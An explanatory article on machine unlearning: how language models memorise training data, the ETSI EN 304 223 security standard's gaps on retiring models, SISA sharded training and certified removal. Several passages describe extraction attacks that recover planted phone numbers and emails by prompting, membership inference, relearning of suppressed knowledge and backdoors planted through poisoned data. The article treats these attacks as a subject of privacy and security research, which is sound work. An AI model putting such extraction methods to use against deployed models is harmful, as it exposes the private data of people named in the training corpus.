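# Machine unlearning and data retention in the security of AI systems

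## How data stays in a trained model, and what removing it means

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen data, knowledge or behaviour no longer affects it, without retraining the model from scratch. Much of the early interest came from privacy law, especially the European Union's right to erasure. Researchers and policymakers have since proposed unlearning for resolving copyright disputes, repairing models whose training data was tampered with, and removing knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. It matters for the security of AI systems because an attacker may be able to extract whatever a model retains. Data retention is a related issue that concerns how long a developer keeps a model's training data, conversations and logs, and for what purpose. The two interfere with each other because a company that erases its old training files protects the people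 named in them but loses the data it would need to train a clean replacement model later.

### From a file to a set of weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next piece of text. The weights are random at the start of training. For each passage in the training corpus, the training program measures the error in the model's prediction and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After training, the model runs on the weights alone, without the corpus.

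Deleting a document from the developer's disks therefore doesn't change the model. The small changes that the document made to the weights remain, combined with those from the rest of the training data, and no index records which document caused which change. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that an engineer can find and delete a row in a database but cannot find a training example among a model's weights. The engineer can instead treat the training dataset as a database, delete the example from it, and train a new model on the rest.

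Much of what a document contributes is general anyway: spelling, grammar, facts that a thousand other documents repeat. Memorisation is the part that stays tied to particular training examples. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use a score for it that goes back to work by Feldman in 2020. Train many models with an example x and many without it, then compare how often each group gets x right:

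mem(x) = P(correct on x after training with x) − P(correct on x after training without x)

If someone mislabels a photograph of a cat as "chair", models trained on it can learn to answer "chair", but models trained without it will not, so the score is high. An ordinary cat photograph with the right label scores close to zero, because the other cats in the data are enough for a model to learn that label.

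### One address, ten copies

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset) on its customer correspondence, and one customer's email address appears in ten of the letters, each time after the same words. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested whether models reproduce such data. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models, repeating each between one and fifty times. Then they gave the models the text that preceded an address or number and checked whether the model produced it.

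With LLaMA-3.2-1B, the attack recovered 16.4% of the values that had appeared five times, 64.4% of those that had appeared ten times and 94.7% of those that had appeared twenty times. With Gemma-3-1B, it recovered almost nothing at ten repetitions and 61.7% at fifty. Because each of these groups contained different addresses, a further experiment tested the same 50 values in one model at several frequencies. Recovery rose from zero at one repetition to 36% at five and 90% at ten. Repetition itself therefore makes values easier to recover, but a number of copies that is safe for one model can be unsafe for another. The set-up favours the attacker somewhat, because the fine-tuning data also included a task of copying personal details out of text. All four models had roughly one or two billion parameters, and the rates for a large commercial model could be much higher or lower.

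Approximate copies also induce memorisation, according to evidence cited in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026), so removing only exact duplicates may not be enough to prevent it. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists larger models, longer prompts, and rare or unique sequences as further factors that increase memorisation. Rarity can have this effect even though repetition does too, because a sequence such as a phone number follows no pattern, and a model can lower its error on it only by storing it.

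Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* that models in the GPT family can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 450 megabytes for a billion parameters. In their experiments, models memorised until they reached that capacity, then memorised less of the particular dataset and generalised more. Memorisation is very uneven across texts and models, which an average like this does not show. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) covers 200 books and 14 models. Most of the models memorised little of many of the books, but Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B appear to have memorised most of several books, and some in full.

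Evidence that a record was in the training data can also be weak evidence that the model will output it. Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to work out whether a given record was in its training data. Noor and colleagues tried one such attack that, on several models, separated training records from unseen ones almost perfectly, scoring above 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In their main experiment, they used the same attack to predict which training records would appear in the model's replies, and it scored 0.544.

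Developers can also try to prevent memorization during training. Differentially private training limits how far any one example can move the weights and adds random noise. When models were trained this way, Noor and colleagues recovered none of the planted values in 9,600 attempts. But LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy at judging how two sentences relate fell sharply, from 78.8% to 47.4%. The task has three possible answers, so guessing would get about a third right.

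### The retrained reference

Researchers split the training data into a forget set, whose influence they want to remove, and a retain set, whose influence they want to keep. To check whether the removal worked, they usually compare the resulting model with a retrained reference, which is a model trained from scratch on the retain set only. They use this reference because it cannot carry any influence from the forget set.

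Write D for the full training data, D_f for the forget set, A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning algorithm. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the aim in roughly this form:

U(D, D_f, A(D)) ≈ A(D without D_f)

On the left, the unlearning algorithm takes the data, the forget set and the trained model, and returns a changed model. The retrained reference is on the right.

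Exact unlearning must produce every possible model with the same probability as retraining without the removed data would. The definition compares probabilities because training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the examples, so the same procedure run twice yields two different models. Approximate unlearning edits the weights to get close to that result, which takes less computation. Some definitions bound the remaining gap with two small numbers, ε and δ, but the methods used on language models usually have no proof that they meet such a bound.

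The formal standard for unlearning requires removing only the extra knowledge that came from training on the forget set, which is less than many people expect. A retrained reference may still get a forgotten example right because it learned enough from the retain set. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model that never saw a particular phone number can still produce it, since the model has learned from other phone numbers what they look like.

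The search for an alternative to full retraining dates to 2015, when Cao and Yang named the problem in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They were concerned with privacy, usability and security, since an attacker can pollute the data from which a malware detector learns. Their method rewrites a learning algorithm so that the model depends on the training data only through a few sums. To forget a record, the system subtracts that record's term from each sum and recomputes the model. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, retraining took more than a day and the subtraction took less than a second. The training of a large neural network can't be reduced to a few sums, because each step depends on the weights produced by all the earlier steps. That leaves full retraining, which is rarely practical at this size because the developer must discard the earlier training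 run, pay for another, and may have to do the same when the next batch of requests arrives. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) add in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that the owners of deployed models often no longer hold the complete original corpus, so they could not retrain faithfully however much they spent.

### What developers may want a model to forget

The relation above takes the forget set as given. For some targets a developer can write that set down, and for others nobody can.

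| Target | Example | Can a developer list the training examples behind it? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal records | A customer's address and phone number | Largely, by searching, though altered copies may escape |
| Copyrighted text | A novel, or a character such as Spiderman | For the text of the novel, largely; for the character, no |
| Poisoned data | Examples that an attacker planted to make the model misbehave | Only if an investigation finds all of them |
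| Hazardous knowledge | How to make a chemical weapon | No, since it can follow from many ordinary scientific texts |
| Unwanted behaviour | Abusive replies | No |

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the word "unlearning" has come to cover two different problems. They use "untraining" for reversing only the effect of training on the listed examples, and the standard for it is a model retrained without those examples. They reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the listed examples illustrate. The standard for unlearning is a model retrained without any example of the concept, including those that nobody listed.

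A model that classifies shapes illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. The forget set holds one star and two circles, and the remaining data has many circles but few stars. After perfect untraining, the model fails on the forgotten star but still recognises the forgotten circles, because it learned what a circle is from the remaining ones. After unlearning, it recognises neither kind of shape. If the forget set includes every star and every circle, the two operations are equivalent.

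A customer who wants her records removed from a model, or a publisher who wants a specific text removed, poses an untraining problem. A government that wants a model to lose its knowledge of nerve agents poses an unlearning problem, and deleting a hundred documents from the training data may achieve nothing if the chemistry textbooks stay in. Removing the effects of poisoned data can be either kind of problem, depending on how much of the data investigators find. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which algorithms that worked when all the corrupted data was known failed badly when researchers knew only part of it.

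The right test also depends on the problem. Membership inference suits untraining. If the attack can no longer detect that the customer's letters were in the training data, that is some evidence that the untraining worked. The test doesn't suit removing knowledge of how to make nerve agents, because a model could pass it on every document in the forget set and still explain the synthesis, having learned it from other data.

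Researchers often work on a language model that somebody else trained, without seeing the corpus, so their forget set may contain text the model never trained on. Under a literal reading of the formal relation, unlearning such text requires no change to the model, since removing documents that were never in the training data leaves that data the same. Much of the work on hazardous knowledge therefore needs a different standard. Triantafillou and colleagues offer one, but only as a sketch, and they concede that it does not cover very general abilities, which may arise from so many examples that no natural subset exists to remove.

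### Three levels of attacker access

A developer who cannot remove knowledge from a model may still try suppression, which makes the knowledge harder to elicit but leaves it in the weights. Most methods called unlearning in generative AI do this, according to Bogen and colleagues. Whether suppression is enough depends on what an attacker can do with the model.

An attacker with prompt-only access can only type text and read the replies, like any user of a web chatbot. Noor and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker, one who knows the words before an address but can't see the weights or the training data. Such an attacker can still try many wordings, automate the search for better ones, and repeat the same question in case a rare answer turns up.

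With fine-tuning access, an attacker can also train the model further on examples they choose. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers change the model without seeing its weights. The danger with this kind of access is relearning, in which removed knowledge returns after a little further training.

An attacker with the full weights can do all of that without the provider seeing it, and can also inspect the model's internal activity, edit the weights directly and remove any filter the provider placed around the model. Everyone has this access to an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download and change.

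*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) classifies attackers a little differently. Its middle level is an attacker who knows the model's architecture and can attempt relearning, and it treats this level as the most relevant for open-source models. That looks too lenient, since anyone who downloads such a model also has the weights. The survey is more useful on how much removal each target requires. Suppression is enough against someone who only prompts a model for copyrighted passages. Removing hazardous knowledge or backdoors requires a model equivalent to one that never trained on the material, and none of the methods reviewed achieves that. A backdoor is misbehaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when a trigger is present. Whoever planted it knows the trigger and can exploit it with prompts alone.

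Alkhatib and colleagues would stop using a retrained model as the reference. They prefer a model that trained on a person's data but is certified not to reveal private facts about that person to one that never trained on the data but may reveal such facts. That preference is reasonable for ordinary users of a hosted model, because the leak itself harms them. Certification is a weaker defence against attackers. The paper's main statistical guarantee holds when new inputs resemble those the developer used for calibration, and attackers look for inputs that do not. Someone who holds the weights can also change the model, and the certificate covers only the version the developer tested.

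## ETSI EN 304 223: a security standard that runs from design to disposal

A company defending an AI system against such attackers can use the European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted it on 8 December 2025. It covers AI systems that organisations intend to deploy, including generative models, but not systems that academics build only for research.

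The standard has 13 principles in five phases: four for design, five for development, one for deployment, two for maintenance and one for end of life. They expand into 72 more detailed provisions, according to Help Net Security's *13 core principles to strengthen AI cybersecurity* (2025). Only two of the 72 deal with disposal.

Provisions that use "shall" are requirements, and those that use "should" are recommendations. An organisation that claims to follow the standard has to meet every requirement but may decide against a recommendation.

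### Who has to do what

ETSI assigns most duties to three roles. Developers create or adapt a model. System operators deploy or maintain it in their own infrastructure. Data custodians control permissions for the data and set the policies for its use. One organisation can hold several roles. For example, a bank that fine-tunes a model and runs it for its customers is both developer and operator, and probably the custodian of the customer data too.

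| Activity | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Documenting training data | Developers record how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it | Developers record the web address of each source and the date and time of collection |
| Testing | Developers put every model they release through a security assessment; operators test before deployment | Both use independent testers; developers check that outputs don't let users reconstruct non-public training data |
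| Updates | Developers supply security updates where possible; operators pass them on to users | Developers treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests |
| Logging | Operators log system and user actions | Operators analyse the logs for anomalies, including signs of data poisoning |
| Disposal | Developers and operators involve data custodians and securely delete data and configuration details | Nothing further |

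ETSI requires this documentation because developers usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all, and good records let them check whether a reported attack reached their dataset. But ETSI only recommends recording the web address and time of collection, the details that would make such a check possible. A developer could meet the requirement with a general account of its web crawl and still be unable to tell whether a particular poisoned page was in it.

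The duties on memorised data are similarly weak. The standard requires developers and operators to analyse the threats to their systems, but only recommends that the analysis cover data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion, in which an attacker infers sensitive facts about the training data from a model's outputs. It also only recommends checking whether users can reconstruct private training data. A developer could skip the kind of extraction test that Noor and colleagues ran and still conform, provided it carried out some other security assessment.

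Retraining can make a model lose correct behaviour, so the UK National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) *Machine learning principles* advises developers to treat a retrained model as a new one. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safety training, so there is a good argument for changing ETSI's "should" to "shall" for retesting after updates.

ETSI sets no period for keeping logs. The UK government commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, to write the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which includes worked examples. In his chatbot example, the operator keeps data about each chat, such as timestamps and session numbers, for one year. He advises against logging full prompts or replies unless the operator anonymises them or needs them for troubleshooting. Keeping logs longer helps investigators trace an attack, but it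 also leaves more data for a thief to steal or a court to demand.

Another recommendation that favours retention is that operators should be able to restore the system to a "known good state" after an attack, which in practice means keeping older versions of the model. Someone has to remember to delete those versions later.

### From a British code to a European standard

The standard began as a British government document. Between May and August 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted on a draft code with 12 principles, none of them about end of life. The consultation received 123 responses, according to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). Of those who answered the question, 80% supported the plan to write a voluntary code and then turn it into a global standard. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

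DSIT also asked whether anything was missing. Half of the 100 respondents to that question said yes, and 48 of them explained what they wanted. Some asked for requirements on "end of life/cessation". Others wanted more detail, or requirements on ethics, data security or topics outside security. DSIT lists all of these as less common themes, meaning that fewer than 15% of the respondents to a question raised each one. If that percentage is based on the 48 written answers, at most seven respondents asked for end-of-life requirements. DSIT does not report what they wanted those requirements to contain.

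DSIT rejected the requests about ethics, bias and safety as outside the code's scope, but it added a thirteenth principle on end of life. It cited the feedback, a wish to align with other international efforts, and the UK's support for a Council of Europe declaration, which refers to an OECD definition under which an AI system's lifecycle can include end of life. None of these reasons involves an attack on a retired model, so DSIT seems to have added the principle more for international consistency than to counter a particular threat.

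DSIT published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. ETSI based a technical specification, TS 104 223, on the Code and published it in April. Between September and December, ETSI put a new version through its approval procedure for European standards. The Code and the European standard have the same 13 principles and almost the same wording. DSIT promised to update the Code to match ETSI's standard, which would take few changes.

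Neither document is law. The Code is voluntary, although a minority of respondents wanted the government to make its requirements mandatory. A company has to comply with EN 304 223 only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it to. ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and to withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. Slovenia's edition, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), appeared on 6 January 2026.

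If the European Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of a law. Standards written for this purpose usually have an annex that matches each provision to a legal requirement. EN 304 223 has no such annex for the EU's AI Act, and ETSI lists the Act only as background reading that is not needed to conform to the standard.

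### Retiring a customer-service model

Suppose a retailer fine-tunes an open-weight model on its support tickets, which contain customers' names, phone numbers and complaints. It runs the model on its own servers for two years and then replaces it. During that time, it gives a copy of the weights to a sister company abroad, which fine-tunes them further on its own tickets and still uses the resulting model.

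The retailer is a developer because it adapted a model, a system operator because it deployed one, and a data custodian because it controls the tickets. The standard requires developers and operators to involve data custodians when decommissioning a model or system, and to "securely delete applicable data and configuration details". ETSI doesn't define "applicable". The provision doesn't mention weights, although the title of the principle refers to both data and model disposal.

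The guides fill some of this gap with examples. For a company that hosts its own fraud-detection model, Sotiropoulos lists historical transaction data, model weights and configurations for deletion. For a chatbot that runs on an outside provider's model, he lists conversation logs, prompt data and configurations, and has data custodians verify that the fine-tuning data has been deleted. He leaves out any fine-tuned weights on the provider's servers, which could hold the same personal details as the data. ETSI (2025) kept both examples in its own guide to the standard and left out the same weights.

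The retailer hosts its own model, so the fraud-detection example fits it better, and the weights should go. A fuller checklist appears in *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of a course on securing AI systems that process personal data. Applied to the retailer, it covers:

- the training and validation copies of the tickets
- the logs of customers' conversations and any feedback they gave
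- backups, and copies in environments used for development or testing
- the model file itself, unless the retailer can show that nobody could extract personal data from it.

Deleting a file may leave its contents in a backup or on the disk. The chapter therefore recommends either destroying the encryption keys, which makes encrypted data unreadable, or overwriting the storage according to SP 800-88, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidelines on erasing storage media. Sotiropoulos cites the same guidelines. They can help the retailer clear its own disks, but not remove copies of the weights from disks it doesn't control.

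The retailer may also have good reasons to keep some of the material. If the model told customers that they were entitled to refunds, for example, the retailer might later need to explain or defend those answers. NCSC advises organisations to consider how long they will need to be able to do this, and whether they will need security logs, model weights or training data for it. It accepts archiving as an alternative to destruction. The retailer may therefore keep a sealed archive that still contains the tickets, which it must protect for as long as the archive exists.

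### The copy at the sister company

The sister company's model is harder to deal with because the duty to delete falls on whoever decides to decommission a system, and the sister company has made no such decision.

Under a separate provision, a developer or operator that transfers or shares ownership of training data or a model must involve data custodians and "securely dispose of these assets". ETSI probably meant that the assets should be securely transferred or deleted, which is what the guides recommend, because the retailer can't share a model and also dispose of it. The retailer would then have to transfer the weights securely, but it wouldn't have to remove the tickets' influence from them first. If it only licensed the weights and kept ownership, the provision may not apply.

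Other duties could at least help the retailer find the copy. The standard requires developers, operators and data custodians to keep an inventory of their assets, including how they depend on one another. It also requires developers to release cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file, for the model components they make available to others. A matching hash shows that two files are identical, so the retailer could use it to recognise an unaltered copy of its weights. The hash will no longer match once the sister company fine-tunes the model, because fine-tuning changes the file.

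The sister company has its own duties as a developer and operator. It has to assess the security risks of an external component, and data custodians have to ensure that the system's use suits the sensitivity of its training data. The company should also test whether users can reconstruct private training data. If a test reveals a customer's phone number, no provision specifically requires the company to retrain the model without the retailer's tickets or remove their influence in some other way. Both companies could therefore conform to the standard while the sister company's model still reveals details from the retailer's tickets.

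The same gap exists before a model is retired. If a customer asks the retailer to erase her records while the model is in service, neither disposal provision applies, because nobody is decommissioning or transferring anything. Data protection law may still require the retailer to act, and ETSI reminds every organisation in the supply chain that it can have such obligations. ETSI comes closest to machine unlearning in an annex to its guide, where it notes that systems containing personal data may need to allow "partial data deletion and model update" at the request of the person affected. The guide imposes no requirements, and the annex doesn't suggest a method.

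### Whether forgetting belongs in a security standard

Security guides differ on how much of a system's life they cover. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* has four phases (design, develop, deploy and operate) and none for end of life. It assigns one of its 15 families of security measures, decommissioning and lifecycle documentation, to the design and operate phases. This is sensible because a company that plans for disposal at the design stage can keep track of its copies from the start. Having a separate phase matters less than requiring someone to deal with the material that remains after a system shuts down.

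Retained data gives attackers something to steal, which is one argument for making forgetting a security duty. NCSC describes a model as "a representation of the data on which it was trained" and warns that attackers can use membership inference or model inversion to learn about that data. These attacks remain possible after a model is retired, and the risk may grow, since a company is less likely to monitor or patch a system it no longer uses. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the NCSC and other agencies, already recommends irretrievably deleting models and cryptographic keys once a process that exposed them is complete.

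The argument is stronger for poisoned data, because an attacker put it there on purpose. EN 304 223 already requires developers and operators to have a recovery plan, and ETSI gives the example of a small developer that discovers poisoned data in an open model. The developer stops accepting contributions, checks its datasets, returns to an earlier version of the model and tests it before using it again. This is a crude form of unlearning, since it also discards everything else the model learned after that version, and it works only if that version predates the poisoning. If no clean version exists, the developer has to retrain the model or find another way to remove the effect, and there is no obvious reason for a standard that requires recovery to omit that case.

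Opponents can reply that most requests to forget have nothing to do with attackers. A person may have a right to erasure even if her data is safe, and a publisher may object to a model reproducing a novel that anyone can buy. These are matters of privacy and copyright, which have their own laws and regulators. Respondents to the UK consultation objected on similar grounds to data protection requirements in the principle on threats, and DSIT removed the provision. Sotiropoulos writes that privacy and data protection law covers only a very small part of the Code. The objection is sound for copyright and most unwanted content, but it is weaker for personal data that an attacker can extract, because keeping confidential data from unauthorised people is ordinary security work, whatever other laws protect the data.

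Verification is a more serious problem. An auditor can inspect a deletion log or a disk's certificate of destruction, but checking that a model has forgotten a set of tickets is much harder. Retraining a model without the tickets for comparison is expensive, and a failed extraction attack may only mean that the auditor didn't try the right prompt. If a standard required forgetting anyway, companies might use a cheap suppression method and claim compliance. Customers would then trust a certificate that gave them little information about the model, and honest companies would bear costs that their competitors avoided.

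This objection would also rule out parts of the existing standard. It requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems are designed and implemented "to withstand adversarial AI attacks", but no test can prove that a language model will withstand every attack. ETSI accepts that considerable risk remains after an organisation has applied its controls. Auditors check whether the organisation took reasonable steps to meet such duties, and they could do the same for forgetting.

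A workable set of duties could therefore omit proof that a model has forgotten something. It could require developers to record all known copies of their weights and all known models fine-tuned from them, and to run extraction tests before releasing a model or handing it over. Developers could also have to include a clause in their contracts that requires recipients to delete or replace copies when a serious leak or poisoning comes to light. An auditor can check all of this from records and test results. In the retailer's case, the contract would oblige the sister company to act if its model leaked the tickets. No contract would help with stolen weights or weights the retailer had published for anyone to download.

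## SISA training: deleting a record by retraining part of a model

EN 304 223 offers no method for removing one customer's records from a model still in use, and few companies could afford to retrain from scratch for every request. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which allows a company to retrain only part of the model. The company must adopt SISA before training the model, because it limits in advance how much of the model any one record can influence.

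### Shards, slices and checkpoints

Suppose a company wants to train a model to sort customer messages into categories, and it has 1,000,000 labelled messages. It splits them at random into 20 shards of 50,000, with each message in exactly one shard, and trains a separate model on each shard. The models share no weights or gradients, so a message can influence only the model for its own shard.

The company also divides each shard into slices, say 50 slices of 1,000 messages each. It trains the shard's model on the first slice and saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights. It then continues training on the first two slices together and saves another checkpoint, adding one slice each time until the model has trained on all 50.

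When a new message comes in, all 20 models classify it and the system combines their answers. The simplest method is a majority vote. Averaging the probabilities that the models assign to each category preserves more information and was more accurate on difficult tasks. The company shouldn't train the combining step on the messages used to train the models, or it would have to retrain that step after a deletion too.

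A customer asks the company to delete a message in slice 31 of shard 7. The company erases the message, loads the checkpoint saved after slice 30, and retrains that shard's model from slice 31 onwards. The other 19 models stay as they are. This is exact unlearning, but the reference for comparison is a group of 20 models retrained without the message, which may be less accurate than one model trained on all the data.

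*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that SISA's guarantee holds only if people choose what to delete without regard to the published models. That condition fails when a customer wants her message deleted because the model revealed something about her, or when an attacker picks deletions by studying the model's answers. The remedy is to draw each shard independently of the others, so a record can land in several shards or in none.

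### Speed and accuracy

With 20 shards, a single deletion takes about a twentieth as much computation as full retraining. Slicing adds a much smaller speedup, at most 1.5 times for a single deletion when averaged over all positions of the record. If the record is in the last of 50 slices, the company repeats only the final stage of training, which is 25.5 times faster than retraining the shard. But most records enter earlier, and deleting one of them means repeating the late stages, which are the longest.

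Bourtoule and colleagues tested the combination of 20 shards and 50 slices, deleting about 0.003% of each dataset in one batch.

| Dataset | Deletion requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (250,000 shopping records, 2 classes) | 8 | 4.63× | under 2 |
| SVHN (about 605,000 images of house numbers, 10 classes) | 18 | 2.45× | under 2 |
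| Mini-ImageNet (about 129,000 photographs, 100 classes) | 4 | 8.01× | 16.7 |
| ImageNet (about 1.28 million photographs, 1,000 classes) | 39 | 1.36× | 19.45 |

The ImageNet figure is for top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses.

The number of requests explains most of the variation in speed. Four requests affect about four of the 20 shards on average, and 39 affect about 17. The accuracy losses come from having too few examples of each class in a shard. ImageNet has roughly 1,280 photographs per class, so each shard's model is trained on only about 64 per class, whereas each Purchase model is trained on thousands.

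Starting from a network already trained on public data, as most companies now do when they build models, recovers much of the accuracy lost to sharding. Bourtoule and colleagues started with a network trained on ImageNet and split CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small images, into 10 shards. Accuracy fell by about 4 points, and top-5 accuracy fell by under 1 point. Sharding can't help remove a person's picture from what the models learned from the public data, though, because every shard's model starts from the same network.

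### 150 requests

After K randomly placed requests, the chance that a given shard is still untouched is (1 − 1/20)^K, or 0.95^K. If the company handles the requests as one batch, it can expect to retrain on this many of its N records:

N × (1 − 0.95^K) − K

A single request affects one shard, and the company retrains on 49,999 messages. With 60 requests, the chance that a given shard needs no retraining is 0.95^60, or about 0.05, so on average one shard in 20 is left alone. With 150 requests, that chance falls to about 0.0005. The chance that any of the 20 shards avoids retraining is then below 1%, and sharding no longer reduces the work. Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit at about three requests per shard, which is 60 here.

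The company could instead act on each request as it arrives. Retraining one shard 150 times takes about as much compute as 7.5 full trainings. That is far less than 150 full trainings would take, but a company that can wait would use even less by collecting the requests and retraining everything once. SISA is therefore most useful when requests are rare or each one is urgent.

More shards would postpone the limit. With 200 shards, 150 requests would leave nearly half the shards untouched, but each model would train on only 5,000 messages. Even on the simple datasets, accuracy fell by more than 5 points when the data was split into more than 20 shards.

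Whether 150 requests is realistic depends on the business. Bourtoule and colleagues cite Google's experience with the right to be forgotten, which suggests about one request per million records. A leak or scandal could produce far more. If the company can predict who will ask, it can put those people's records together in a few small shards. In a simulation with three countries whose residents made requests at different rates, this reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. Bourtoule and colleagues note that grouping records this way could also make the model less fair if the people it treats badly are the most likely to request deletion.

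When data is sharded at random, deleting a whole category requires retraining every shard's model, because every shard holds some of that category's records. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts SISA to this problem for image classifiers, using structured subsets of the data to limit the retraining.

### Keeping data in order to delete it

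To delete one customer's message, the company needs the other 49,999 messages in the shard. It can't know which shard the next request will affect, so it has to keep the whole training set for as long as it uses the model. It also needs an index showing which shard and slice hold each person's messages. With 20 shards of 50 slices, it has to store 1,000 checkpoints, one per slice. After deleting a message in slice 31, the company must destroy that shard's old checkpoints from slice 31 onwards, along with any backups, because the message influenced their weights.

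Storage is cheap compared with computing. In 2019, cloud providers charged roughly 2 to 6 cents a month to store a gigabyte, and at least 25 cents an hour for a graphics processor. The bigger problem is security, since the company now has to guard a full set of customer messages, an index of the people in it and a thousand partly trained models. Erasing the messages early would remove that burden, but the company could then no longer use SISA to honour a deletion request.

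Customers also have to trust the operator. Bourtoule and colleagues assume the operator is honest and suggest that regulators could audit its code. A training log would be weaker evidence than such an audit. Alkhatib and colleagues cite work showing that a developer can produce a log of training without a particular record that ends in the same weights as a run that used it.

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a way to achieve exact deletion in language models without shards, again by keeping more records. During training, the system logs the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates, and saves checkpoints. To delete an example, it returns to the last checkpoint before that example first appeared and replays the rest of the run with a zero-weight dummy example in its place. In a test on Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, the replay removed a random 5%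 of the examples, and all 2.8 billion parameters matched those from a separate run that gave the same examples zero weight.

This shows that exact deletion is possible in a model with billions of parameters, under narrow conditions. The experiments replayed only further training of existing models, on a single graphics processor. The method can't remove anything from an unlogged run, and deleting scattered examples takes a lot of computation. If 150 deleted examples each appear once, at random points in a run, the first will on average come within the first 1% of the run, so the system must replay almost everything. The log keeps the deleted examples' identifiers to mark their places, although the replay doesn't need their text.

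Abdullah X also describes systems that apply SISA's idea to language models. S3T, for example, isolates parts of the data in separate small components added to the model. This avoids training 20 complete models and running all of them for every reply, but it works only for data used to train those components.

### Certified removal

A company could also skip the retraining and adjust the weights directly, provided it can prove that the result is close enough to a retrained model. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, defined what "close enough" means. As before, D is the training data, A the training procedure and U the unlearning algorithm. The forget set D_f holds a single record. Removal is (ε, δ)-certified if both of these hold for every set of models T:

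P(U(D, D_f, A(D)) is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D without D_f) is in T) + δ

P(A(D without D_f) is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(U(D, D_f, A(D)) is in T) + δ

T might be the set of models that complete a certain customer's phone number correctly. Under the first line, the probability of getting such a model from unlearning is at most e^ε times the probability of getting one from retraining, plus a small allowance δ. The second line sets the same limit in the other direction, because a model that was unusually unlikely to produce the number would also reveal that someone had removed it. When ε and δ are both zero, the two probabilities are equal and the unlearning is exact.

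At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7. Leaving δ aside, an attacker who starts out thinking it equally likely that the company removed a record or never had it could become at most 73% sure by studying the model. This protection is useful but weaker than the claim by Guo and colleagues that membership inference will be unsuccessful on removed data.

Having weights close to those of a retrained model is not enough for certification, because even a small difference can reveal that a deleted record was in the training data. In a simple model with one weight per customer, each weight might stay at zero unless that customer's record was in the training data. If unlearning shrinks a weight from 0.8 to 0.001, anyone who sees the 0.001 knows the record was there. Guo and colleagues therefore add random noise to the training objective before any deletion request arrives, so that an observer can't distinguish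 such small remaining weights from noise.

The removal itself is one correction to the weights, called a Newton step:

new weights = old weights + H⁻¹Δ

Δ is the removed record's contribution to the slope of the training error, and H describes how that error curves for the remaining records. For least-squares regression, the step produces exactly the retrained model. For logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, it leaves a small error that shrinks as the dataset grows. The errors from successive removals add up, so the company sets a limit on the total at the start and retrains from scratch once it reaches that limit.

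Guo and colleagues proved the guarantee for regularised linear models with a convex loss, meaning that the training error has a single lowest point. They also attached such a model to a network trained on public data. In a test on photographs of scenes, this classifier could handle more than 10,000 removals, each over 250 times faster than retraining. Its accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 88.6% for a version that supported no removals. The company would have this lower accuracy even if nobody asked for a deletion.

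### Certificates for neural networks

The training error of a neural network has many low points, and Guo and colleagues left such models as an open problem. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by adding enough noise to hide the model's starting weights. One version of the method first caps the overall size of the weights, then trains on the retain set for a limited number of steps, capping the size of each step and adding noise to the weights. Ordinary training afterwards restores the lost accuracy. The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the training error, but it compares the result with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps, not with the retrained reference.

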